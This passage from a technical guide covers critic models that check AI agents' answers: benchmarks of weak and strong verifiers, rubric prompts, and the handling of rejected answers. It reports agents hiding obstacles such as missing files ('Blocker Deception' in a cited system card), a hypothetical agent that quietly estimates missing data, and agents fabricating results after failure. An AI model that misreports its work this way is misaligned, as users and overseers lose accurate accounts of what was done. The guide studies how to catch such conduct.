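| Full method | 30 (71.43%) | 10 | 75% | 76% |

The critic without look-ups rejected only six answers and was right each time. It caught obvious problems, such as failed actions, but missed invented facts, overconfident claims and reliance on secondary sources. Its perfect precision would badly mislead a developer who looked at nothing else, because the answers it passed were right 57 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent before any check.

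Web access alone brought the catch rate to just under half. The critic that solved the task again had the same tools as the full method, but it was prone to the same reasoning errors that had misled the agent. Narrow questions help avoid these errors because the critic doesn't have to repeat the agent's whole chain of reasoning. MirageCheck, the method for medical images described earlier, uses a similar idea.

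The full method also rejected 10 of the 48 right answers, compared with three for the critic that solved the task again. Each look-up is another chance to open the wrong page or misread the right one. For this agent, which was wrong almost half the time, ten more catches were probably worth seven more false alarms. For an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, the same rates would produce about 24 more catches and 131 more false alarms per 1,000 answers. If the program sent that agent's rejected answers back for revision, the full method would be better only when the harm rate was below about 18 percent of the repair rate.

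With only 42 wrong answers, the margin of error on the 71 percent catch rate is about 14 points. The ranking of the three critics is more reliable than the exact gaps between them. A current model would probably be a better critic than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Why more rounds stopped helping

Wan and colleagues then ran the method in a loop. After a rejection, the agent received up to three instructions and tried again. The loop ended when the judge gave a score of 3 or 4, or after ten rounds. The instructions could include the right answer if the critic had found it, so in some cases the critic may have solved the task instead of the agent.

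| Rounds of feedback | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, web questions | 51.1% | 58.9% | 63.3% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| GAIA, other questions | 53.6% | 53.6% | 56.2% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| GAIA, all 165 questions | 52.2% | 56.5% | 60.1% | 58.9% | 58.3% | 58.9% |

Each round corrected some wrong answers, but false alarms also led to some right answers being changed to wrong ones. Accuracy peaked around the fourth round because corrections were more common at first but fell off quickly, while new errors kept appearing.

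Corrections become rarer because the agent fixes the easy errors first. Wrong answers that the judge passes leave the loop for good, and a growing share of the rest are ones the agent can't fix. False alarms continue because the judge checks every new answer, including those the agent has just corrected. At the rate in the ablation, the judge rejects a right answer about one time in five. Accuracy stops rising when the two effects balance, that is, when (1 − p)cr equals pfh for the answers still in the loop.

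The exact round at which accuracy peaked means little. On the web questions, accuracy fell by only one question out of 90 between the fourth round and the tenth. On xbench-DeepSearch, accuracy rose from 41 to 47 percent after two rounds, fell back to 41 after the third and ended at 44. It is safer to conclude that nearly all the benefit came within the first four rounds.

Scores on web questions rose 11 points over ten rounds, while scores on the other questions rose just over one, which fits the idea that most of the gain came from looking things up. The pattern did not appear with GPT-4.1, which gained between two and three points on both kinds of question. Wan and colleagues don't report how well the agent does with the same number of new attempts but no feedback, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic.

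### Giving the critic one claim

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report from the Apodex Team, describes a system in which a lead agent divides a long task among other agents. The system's critics have an even narrower job than DeepVerifier's. Each receives one claim, the evidence for it and the relevant task requirement, then tries to refute the claim, for example by searching for a counterexample, consulting a different kind of source, or checking a name, date, number or formula.

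The Apodex Team gives two reasons for this design. A critic that reads the agent's whole trajectory easily adopts the same assumptions. A critic that solves the whole problem again can make new mistakes, which leaves the lead agent with two unreliable lines of reasoning to reconcile. In this account, checking is easier because the critic's task is smaller, and the critic doesn't need to be a larger model.

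A narrow check also makes the result easier to use. The critic reports which claim failed, what evidence contradicts it and what needs fixing, so the lead agent can reopen only that part of the work. In one mode, the software won't accept a final answer until the lead agent has used an independent critic at least once. The lead agent can satisfy that rule without having a critic examine the claim that matters.

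There is little evidence for this design. The full team of agents outscored a single agent on most of the tests, including DeepSearchQA, a test of multi-step web research, where it scored 92.4 against 88.2. But the team also ran searches in parallel and used more computation, and no experiment removed only the critics. DeepVerifier's ablation is better evidence for narrow questions, although it used an older model.

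The critic's verdict also depends on which claim and evidence it is given. If the lead agent submits "Norvane's revenue was $412 million" with a passage copied from the directory without its footnote, a critic that reads only this material will find that the evidence supports the claim. The critic needs to be able to open the directory page or, better, the annual report.

### Errors that only a look-up can expose

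A critic that only reads the answer can catch errors that show in the text, such as a contradiction, a sum that doesn't add up or an unanswered part of the question. It can also catch errors that conflict with information the model already has. But many confident wrong answers are consistent and well written, and their only fault is that they contradict a source outside the text.

A critic with tools can catch these. It can find that a figure belongs to another year, that a cited page doesn't contain the claim, that a secondary source miscopied a number or that a quoted report doesn't exist. This matters for research agents because errors in finding sources were the largest class among the 555 errors that Wan and colleagues collected.

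This works only if a source that settles the question exists and the critic can reach it and read it correctly. Searching more widely is not always enough. If ten websites have copied the directory's figure for Norvane, a critic that checks all ten will see the wrong figure confirmed each time, but it would find the error by opening the annual report.

Looking things up also helps little when the critic misunderstands the question in the same way as the agent. Suppose a user asks for the revenue of Norvane's pump division, and the agent returns the revenue of the whole company. If the critic checks whether the annual report gives that figure as Norvane's revenue, it will find the figure there and pass a wrong answer that seems to be supported by a reliable source.

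## Whether the critic must be as capable as the agent

Checking one claim against a source sounds like work for a small model, which would be faster and cheaper than the agent. Developers often use the strongest model available instead, as Zhou and colleagues note, on the assumption that a model judges answers about as well as it can produce them. Taken to its limit, this view holds that a critic weaker than the agent is useless or even harmful. "Weaker" here means that the critic would get fewer of the agent's tasks right if it attempted them itself. The view rests on three premises:

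- To see that an answer is wrong, a critic must be able to find the right one.
- Stronger agents make subtler errors, which weaker models can't see.
- A critic that is out of its depth either waves answers through or rejects good ones.

### Rejecting an answer without knowing the right one

Someone who can't multiply 4,387 by 2,915 can still reject an answer that ends in 3, because any multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5. A contradiction, a failed test or a counterexample can likewise show that an answer is wrong without revealing the right one.

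*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on much harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, taking about 90 minutes per solution. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, which left 42 fully correct solutions and 158 with at least one wrong step. The critics then judged every step without seeing the official solutions. The table treats a solution as rejected if the critic faulted any step, and its counts are derived from the published percentages.

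| Critic | Wrong solutions rejected, of 158 | Right solutions rejected, of 42 | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 8 | 8.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 122 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 1 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 1 | 1.2 |

Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's own 72 solutions were fully right, yet it rejected 59 percent of the wrong ones. A critic can therefore reject many wrong answers to problems it can't solve. But Sonnet 4 may have faulted the wrong step in many of them. When asked for the first wrong step, it identified it in only 26 percent of the wrong solutions. Where it faulted the wrong step, a gate would still have stopped the answer, but the agent would have received a misleading critique.

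The results at the bottom of the table support the opposing view. GPT-4.1 approved 86 percent of the wrong steps and Llama-3.3-70B approved 90 percent, so a pass from either is very weak evidence that a step is correct. The critics rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard maths problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic needs some minimum of that ability. A model's size is a poor guide to it. On a 100-point score that combines the catch and false-alarm rates for single steps, Llama-3.3-70B got 18, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20B got 60 at its lowest reasoning setting and 71 at its highest. A majority vote over as many as 16 verdicts at the lowest setting barely improved on a single verdict.

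Pandit and colleagues also report that the three agents were right more often when judging their own steps than when writing them, and they take this as a sign that critics may not need to be as powerful as agents. But a critic that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the agent, because it would agree with the mathematicians only on the correct steps. The difference shows only that the agents rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

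Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, answer about 4,400 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. They measured a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models got it right. On questions of medium difficulty, a critic's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability to answer, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent, where 50 is chance, and on hard general knowledge and reasoning questions it hardly rose.

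Solving ability matters partly because critics often compare an answer with their own solution. In 39 percent of false alarms on hard problems, the critic's own solution contained a mistake. But solving ability does not guarantee good judgment. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on reasoning about sound recordings, one model answers fairly well but is a much weaker critic, while two others that answer less well are competitive critics.

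### Subtler errors from stronger agents

There is good evidence that stronger agents make subtler errors. As described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B caught far fewer of a strong model's maths errors than of a weak model's. In the olympiad test, critics found Claude Sonnet 4's errors easiest to catch and Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardest.

A stronger critic would not necessarily catch these errors. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as critics, measuring how much the share of right answers rose when a program kept only the answers that the critic passed. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the agent got stronger, and on very easy and very hard problems. In these cases a developer could replace the large critic with the small one and lose little, but only because neither helped much. With strong agents, the gain peaked at about 10 percentage points for either critic.

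A strong critic helps most when the agent is fairly weak. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, the small model Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, but if a developer upgrades the agent today and keeps the old critic, the critic's catch rate will probably still fall.

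### Passing too much or rejecting too much

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested newer models in a procedure they call prover–verifier deliberation. The agent states its answer, supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately, and adds a short argument. The critic sees these but not the agent's private reasoning. It accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the agent replies and the critic decides again, for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as accepted only if the agent never changed it.

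The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracies, with every answer that was not accepted counted as rejected.

| Agent and critic | Test | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
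| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 48% | 16% | 1.6 |
| The same, at least one challenge required | GPQA | 68% | 27% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 95% | 46% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | GPQA | 73% | 42% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 77% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 35% | 31% | 1.1 |
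| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 61% | 33% | 1.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller version of the agent it judged, yet 83 of the 85 answers it accepted were right. It achieved this by being very strict. In chemistry, it rejected all 36 wrong answers but also 42 of the 57 right ones. Sedoc and colleagues credit it with spotting broken steps in derivations without knowing the answer. That can be only part of the explanation, since accepting 15 of the 93 chemistry answers at random would have let through only about six wrong ones. Such a strict critic would help only a program that can send more than half of its questions to a person.

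Haiku 4.5's reliability as a critic varied with the subject. On the science questions, its acceptance raised the odds that an answer was right, but on Humanity's Last Exam it accepted 33 percent of the wrong answers and 23 percent of the right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it half recognized and accepted claims it couldn't assess. Chance may also have contributed, since the gap would be only about twice its standard error even if this pair answered all 513 questions that the strongest pair did. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acceptance was again a sign that an answer was right, but the agent changed along with the critic, so the critic's strength may not fully explain the improvement.

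A weak critic can miss errors or flag correct answers, and a small change in its instructions can make one failure rarer and the other more common. Requiring Haiku to make at least one challenge raised its catch rate by 20 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 11.

The newest critics in these experiments are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5-pro, the latter in one further test. No study in this section tests a GPT-6 or Claude Fable model as a critic.

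### When a weaker model rewrites the answer

The clearest evidence of harm comes from systems where the critic can replace the answer. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, formed pairs from 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. In each pair, one model answered, and the other read the full response, was told it might be right or wrong, and gave its own final answer.

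When the weaker model of a pair reviewed the stronger, accuracy fell significantly in 22 of 48 combinations and rose in 8, with an average loss of 1.6 points. Harm was more common when the models' own accuracies differed by at least 14 points: review lowered accuracy in 10 of those 13 combinations. In the worst coding result, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12 points. A gate that lets the critic only pass or reject an answer avoids some of this harm, because the weaker model never writes the final answer.

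Stronger reviewers erred instead by following the answer they were reviewing. One question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 when it worked alone, but as the reviewer it wrote down the correct limit of 31, then copied Llama's list and confirmed 10. When the first model missed a question that a stronger reviewer could answer alone, the final answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

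In 47 of 48 combinations, a stronger reviewer was no more accurate than when it answered alone, and on average it was 3.1 points less accurate. This casts doubt on the rule that a critic should be at least as capable as the agent. A developer with a more capable model may get better results by using it as the agent.

### What GPT-3.5 got right 95 percent of the time

One result seems to refute the claim that a critic must be as capable as the agent. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7 percent of a set of maths questions correctly, but that GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, agreed with 95.3 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques.

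The figures come from a contest among eight models. Each model wrote and answered its own questions in 44 areas of mathematics, and a question stayed in the contest only if the other models failed to refute its author's answer. The other models then answered it, and the author either accepted each answer or alleged a specific error. GPT-3.5 produced valid questions in only 8 of the 44 areas, so its critiques may have dealt with easier questions than the ones it failed to answer.

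The 95.3 percent is also a poor measure of whether GPT-3.5 could tell right answers from wrong ones. Marro and colleagues publish an F1 score beside it, which is defined as

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + errors)

The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives. If there were none, all agreements would be true positives, and an agreement rate of a would give F1 = 2a ÷ (1 + a). For a = 0.953 that is 0.976, exactly the published score, and the other seven models' scores fit almost as closely. Nearly all the agreements were therefore of one kind. Perhaps the comparison covered only alleged errors, in which case the figure leaves out the errors that GPT-3.5 missed. Or perhaps almost every answer deserved the same verdict, in which case a critic that always gave that verdict would have done about as well.

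In a separate part of the study, models judged disputes after seeing the question, the answer, the alleged error and a debate between the two sides. Marro and colleagues report that even weak models agreed well with human judges. But when the automated judges were unanimous, they upheld 566 allegations and rejected 10, so a judge that always upheld the allegation would have matched them 98 percent of the time. The debate also made judging easier, because the answering model often admitted the mistake and judges were instructed to treat an admission as confirmation. Yet in one published case, GPT-3.5 ruled that an answer was correct even though the answering model had conceded that it confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator. GPT-3.5 had acknowledged the mistake in its own explanation.

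Marro and colleagues make a sound theoretical point. In many fields, someone can show that a long answer is wrong with one short piece of evidence, such as a failed test or a counterexample to a lemma, which a judge can check without understanding the whole answer. Judging a specific allegation takes less skill than finding the error, but the critic in a gate usually has to do both.

### Combining many weak critics

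If one weak critic isn't enough, a developer could try several. In an earlier example, a critic's pass tripled the odds that an answer was right. Three such critics with independent errors would multiply the odds by 27 if they all passed the answer. For an agent that is right one time in ten, the odds would go from 1:9 to 27:9, so 75 percent of the answers that all three passed would be right.

Real critics differ in quality and share errors. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, address the differences in quality with a method called Weaver. It turns each critic's scores into yes/no votes and drops critics that carry little information. It then estimates the reliability of the rest from how often each pair agrees, using labels for only about 1 percent of the questions. This works because, if critics err independently,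 two accurate ones will agree more often than two poor ones. Weaver then gives more weight to votes from the more reliable critics.

Llama-3.3-70B generated 100 answers to each question in four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions, and up to 33 critics helped choose among the answers.

| How the program chose an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
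| Equal average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

Adding critics without weighting them brought almost no improvement, but weighting them recovered most of the possible gain. The gains levelled off as Weaver added more critics. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to errors that the critics share on hard questions.

"Weak" here means imperfect, not weaker than the agent. The critics had 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the largest were about the agent's size. A follow-up test gives better evidence for a small critic. The researchers trained a model with 0.4 billion parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. But the model learned from the scores of far larger models on 80 percent of the same question set, so the test shows that a small model can learn one particular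 check well but shows little about how it would do on a new task.

Weaver also had 100 answers to choose from. Choosing among answers, as the search agents in the previous section did, is easier than a gate's job.

### A quoted figure and a long proof

Suppose a small critic has Norvane's 2025 annual report open and must check the agent's figure of $412 million for 2025 revenue. It only has to find the revenue line, choose the 2025 column and compare two numbers, so even a model that would never have found the report could do this. The critic could still choose the wrong column, because annual reports usually print the previous year's figures alongside the current ones. This report shows $368 million under 2025 and $412 million under 2024, and a careless critic will find "412" on the page and pass the incorrect answer.

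*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small critics on an even simpler check. It gave 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The best critic, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, judged 89.6 percent of solutions correctly, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B judged 87.8 percent correctly. The top critics scored 92 to 97 percent on maths but only 76 to 80 percent on everyday common sense.

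These percentages probably overstate the critics' ability. On the grade-school maths problems, the two models whose work they judged got 95 and 82 percent right, so a critic that approved everything would have scored about 89 percent. Letting a small critic reason before giving its verdict can help a great deal. On one test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B scored 71 percent with a one-word verdict and 95 percent when it could reason first. On maths, though, most of the models did better with the one-word verdict.

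Proofs are harder for a critic to check. One olympiad problem in *Hard2Verify* asks for which real numbers α the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers, so a proof has to rule out every other number. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such a number as an integer m plus a fraction β, but considered only odd m with β of at least 2/3. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved this step, but the mathematicians rejected it because it leaves out cases such as even m with β below 1/3.

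The number 0.2 falls into that gap, with m = 0 and β = 0.2. It isn't a solution, because the sum is 1 for n = 5, but this part of the proof doesn't show that. Almost any model could answer if asked whether 0.2 is an odd number plus a fraction of at least 2/3. A critic reading the proof from start to finish has a harder task, because it has to notice the missing case by thinking of a number like 0.2 itself.

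A critic must be competent at the check it is given, but it may not need to be as capable as the agent. A small model may be good enough to compare a figure with a table. A critic told to "find anything wrong with this proof" also has to work out what to look for, which can take nearly as much skill as writing the proof. A stronger model or a fixed rule can sometimes decide what to look for instead, for example by requiring the critic to compare every figure with its source.

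A critic must also be able to follow its instructions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that models with 32 billion parameters or fewer struggled to return verdicts in the required format as the prompts and material became more complex.

The narrower claim is useful because a developer can measure competence in advance, using the critic's catch and false-alarm rates on that particular check. General rankings are a poor substitute for these measurements, as Haiku's different results on the two sets of questions show.

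### Whether parity is enough

A critic as capable as the agent may not help. Zhang and Shrestha tested 26 combinations in which a weaker model reviewed a stronger one whose accuracy was less than 8 points higher. Review improved the result in 7 of them and made it significantly worse in another 7.

A critic as capable as the agent may also share its errors, as the tests of independence showed. In the olympiad test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's catch rate was lowest on its own solutions. But GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so part of the reason may be that those errors were harder to spot.

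In an experiment by Sedoc and colleagues, a weaker critic did better than one as capable as the agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both agent and critic in a single response and had to raise at least one challenge, it rejected 52 percent of its wrong answers and 33 percent of its right ones. With the same requirement, the smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected 68 percent of Sonnet's wrong answers and 27 percent of its right ones. However, Haiku had the advantage of a separate session, and the comparison doesn't show how a second Sonnet session would have done. A separate critic can also be too weak to help. In Song's experiment, the lightest outside reviewer did no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

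A critic that is only as capable as the agent is most useful when it has something the agent lacked. *VeriHarness* gives disagreement between several attempts as one example. If three runs of the Norvane agent return $412 million and a fourth returns $368 million, a critic using the same model has a specific conflict to investigate and could settle it by opening the annual report. If all four runs relied on the company directory, no conflict would draw the critic's attention to the year.

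## What the critic sees, what it returns and what follows a rejection

A critic that runs on the same model as the agent needs evidence that the agent lacked, or a more specific question. The developer provides these by choosing what to show the critic and what to ask it, and also decides how the critic reports its verdict and what the program does with a rejected answer.

### What to show the critic

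The critic's smallest possible input is the task and the answer. This keeps the call short, but the critic misses any error that doesn't show in that text, as in the Norvane case.

If the critic also has the sources, or a browser to open them, it can compare the answer with the evidence. Anthropic does this in Outcomes, a feature of its hosted agent service. The critic, called a grader, gets a rubric, the finished work and the same tools as the agent, but never sees the agent's reasoning. According to the feature's documentation, *Define outcomes*, the separate context keeps the agent's choices from influencing the grader. The research-plan decisions described earlier support this, since models chose better without the previous agent's files.

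Some errors, however, show only in how the agent worked. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system of agents that simulates materials atom by atom. Its main focus is what the paper calls silent errors, where a simulation finishes normally but gives a plausible but wrong result. In a task to measure how well a material conducts heat, the agent often left a necessary option out of a command. The simulation still ran, and the mistake was visible only in the script.

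Paimon's critics read the agent's full history for each subtask, including its instructions, tool calls and results. On the heat task, adding the critics raised the share of correct scripts from 72 to 95 percent. The critics ran on GPT-5 and the agent on the smaller GPT-5-mini, so part of the gain probably comes from the stronger model.

A full trajectory also contains the reasoning behind the agent's mistakes, and it can run to millions of tokens. Paimon limits the length by reviewing one subtask at a time. A developer can limit the influence of the reasoning by giving the critic only the tool calls and their results.

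| The critic sees | Norvane's $412 million | A missing file the answer doesn't mention | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and answer | Looks fine | Looks fine | Fluent errors pass |
| Task, answer and sources | The year is wrong | Often looks fine | The run itself stays hidden |
| Whole trajectory | The year is wrong | The error message is visible | The agent's reasoning can sway the critic |
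| Tool calls and results only | The year is wrong | The error message is visible | The record may still be very long |

### Obstacles that the answer leaves out

Current models do fail to report problems like the missing file in the table. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the new models, released in November 2026, more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on both models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), notes that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of whether they behave as intended.

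Suppose a user asks for Norvane's total revenue over five years and provides a folder of annual reports. The 2023 report is missing, so the agent estimates that year's revenue from adjacent years and returns a total without mentioning the gap. A critic that checks the figures from the four remaining reports will find them all correct. The "file not found" message that would reveal the gap appears only in the trajectory.

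With a good rubric, the critic can catch some omissions without seeing the trajectory. If the rubric requires a figure and a source for each of the five years, the critic will flag the missing source for 2023. But this works only if the developer knows in advance what a complete answer contains.

The gate also has to cover the final report. In 30 full runs of Paimon, four simulations fell just short of the required statistical quality, and the lead agent reported their results anyway. Three of the reports included a warning, but the fourth did not. Paimon's critics could not catch this omission because they review the subtasks but not the lead agent's report to the user.

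OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. Asking the agent to report obstacles is an easy first step, but it depends on the agent complying. The program can also collect every tool call that returned an error and have the critic identify which ones the answer should have mentioned. Ordinary code can compile this list, but the list will omit obstacles that produce no error message, such as a search that returns only irrelevant pages.

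### Why "Is this correct?" is a weak question

A critic asked "Is this correct?" can simply judge whether the answer sounds right, and a confident wrong answer usually does. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's feature, warns that a grader will approve everything by default. Its example is a research brief on charging stations for electric cars, which has to cover demand charges, the fees that utilities base on a customer's peak power use. A grader told to check that the brief covers them can find a paragraph on the subject and approve it without opening a source, but one told to find a figure in dollars per kilowatt, or as a share of operating costs, has to produce that figure.

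Separate criteria also prevent a strong part of the answer from hiding a weak one, and show the agent what to fix. For the revenue question, the developer could give the critic this prompt:

```
Question: What was Norvane's revenue in 2025?
Proposed answer: Norvane's 2025 revenue was $412 million.
Attached: the agent's tool calls and their results.
You may open any web page. Do not change anything.
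```

Check each criterion separately. Quote the passage that
settles it and name the page where you found it.

1. Period: the figure covers the 2025 financial year.
2. Source: the figure appears in Norvane's own 2025 annual
   report. Directories, news and search snippets don't count.
3. Measure: the figure is revenue for the whole company,
   not profit or the revenue of one division.
4. Amount: the number, unit and currency match the report.
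5. Obstacles: the answer mentions any failed step that
   could change the figure.

Ignore style, length and rounding to the nearest million.
Mark each criterion MET, NOT MET or CANNOT CHECK.
End with one line: VERDICT: PASS if all five are MET,
otherwise VERDICT: REJECT.
```

Several of these lines follow advice from Nowicki and Bhat. The second criterion rules out the likely shortcut of confirming the figure on another site that copied it. The prompt describes what counts as proof but doesn't prescribe a tool, because a check tied to one command silently fails to run when that command is unavailable. The list of things to ignore keeps the critic from rejecting a right answer over its wording.

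A rubric covers only the errors its author foresaw. If Norvane later corrected its 2025 accounts, the old figure would meet all five criteria and still be wrong. Rubrics are also hard to write for an agent that may receive any question. A developer can prepare rubrics for common types of question, such as company figures, and use a general one for the rest. Nowicki and Bhat suggest giving Claude a good finished example and having it turn the example's strengths into criteria.

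### What the critic returns

A rejection should include the verdict, the failed criteria and the evidence for each. For the Norvane answer, the critic might return:

```
Period: NOT MET. The directory's footnote gives 2024.
Source: NOT MET. The figure comes from a company directory.
Measure: MET. The directory lists total annual revenue.
Amount: NOT MET. The 2025 annual report gives $368 million.
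Obstacles: MET. The log contains no failed steps.
VERDICT: REJECT
```

The program needs only the verdict on the last line. The agent can use the rest to revise the answer, and a person can use it to check whether the critic was right. The verdict comes last because a model writes its tokens in order, so a verdict at the top could not draw on the evidence written below it. If the verdict line is missing or garbled, the program should hold the answer back. Otherwise, answers would pass the gate whenever the critic failed.

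*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) tested a critic with a similar form of output, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps and automatic tests then check the apps' state. The critic reads the agent's work so far and runs in a copy of the apps restored to the step under review. It is instructed to check the agent's claims against the live state of the apps before judging them, without changing anything. It then writes a critique under four headings (requirements, truthfulness, blocker and problem) and ends with a line that begins "VERDICT:". If the verdict is "incorrect", it adds a corrected next step as code.

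Read access lets the critic check an agent's account of what it did against the actual result, which may differ. For example, an agent can report that it sent a payment when the payment app shows none. Write access would be dangerous because a critic that tried the payment itself could send the money twice. In this design, the critic works on a copy, which protects against this even if the critic ignores its instructions.

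Paimon uses finer grades. Two critics each vote "Pass", "Concern", "Reject" or "Malicious". "Malicious" is for an agent that fabricates a result after detecting that it has failed. One "Malicious" vote fails the subtask, and one "Reject" sends it back for revision. A "Concern" sends it back only if both critics raise one.

### Outcomes as a worked example

Anthropic made Outcomes available to developers in May 2026. The developer describes the task for the agent and supplies a rubric for the grader, without which the feature won't run. After each draft, the grader checks the work in its own context window and returns an explanation of which criteria passed or failed. By default the loop allows three iterations, and the developer can raise this to 20. Each evaluation ends with one of five results:

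| Result | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The work meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| `needs_revision` | At least one criterion failed | The agent gets the feedback and tries again |
| `max_iterations_reached` | The loop reached its limit without a pass | The agent takes one last turn, which the grader doesn't check |
| `failed` | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the task | The session goes idle |
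| `interrupted` | Someone stopped the work | The developer can set a new outcome |

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on hard problems. In Anthropic's internal tests, success improved by 8.4 percent for Word documents and 10.1 percent for PowerPoint files. These figures combine the effects of the rubric, the grader and the extra attempts. Anthropic doesn't report the grader's catch or false-alarm rates, so the results don't show how reliable its verdicts are.

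In the published run in Nowicki and Bhat's guide, the agent that wrote the brief on charging stations and the grader both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rubric had seven criteria for the content and three checks for each citation. The grader had to open the cited page, find the exact quotation and decide whether it supported the claim.

The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges and took the net loss of EVgo, a charging company, from a news article. The rubric required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The agent then cited a page on the SEC's website, but the grader rejected the brief again because the page was a press release attached to a different kind of filing. The third version passed. It cited a better source than the second but gave the same net loss, $126.7 million.

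The approved brief still contained an error of the kind the Norvane agent made. One criterion in the rubric required EVgo's most recent report. The run took place in May 2026, when the annual report for 2025 was already due, but the brief gave the loss for 2024. The grader marked the criterion as fully met. The criterion also covered the type of loss, the company and the type of source, and the grader's explanations mention the date only in passing. A separate criterion for the date would have required the grader to give a verdict on it.

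### Revise, restart, withhold or escalate

Revision keeps the agent's work and adds the critique to its context. It suits the Norvane case, since the critic has already found the annual report and the agent only has to correct one figure. But if the critic rejected a correct answer, the agent may change it to a wrong one.

Li and colleagues measured this risk on AppWorld. They took runs that had succeeded, inserted a message of advice or criticism at a random step and let the agent continue from there. Average success fell by up to 14 points for one agent and 32 for another, depending on the kind of message. Rerunning an agent can change the result even without a message, so the messages may not have caused the whole drop.

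Restarting in a fresh context removes a false lead from the agent's context but requires another full run. It helps most when the error arose by chance in that run. A restarted Norvane agent would probably open the same directory again unless the program passed on the critic's findings.

The program can also return to a step partway through the run. Li and colleagues built a monitor that reads signals of uncertainty from a finished run, decides whether to intervene and picks a step to return to. It raised one agent's score on AppWorld from 69.0 to 73.4 percent and another's from 65.5 to 66.5 percent. Intervening in every run lowered the second agent's score by 9.9 points. The best step to return to was usually not the first mistake. In failed runs that an intervention could rescue, the most useful steps for intervening lay in the middle, while the step that a model judged to be the first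 error tended to lie in the last third.

A program can withhold a rejected answer even if the agent can't repair it. Spiral, a writing service that uses Outcomes, returns only drafts that meet its rubric. For factual questions, withholding is better than answering if a wrong answer does enough harm, about 1.4 times the good of a right one in the earlier example. The program should still tell the user what is missing, for example that it could not confirm a revenue figure for 2025.

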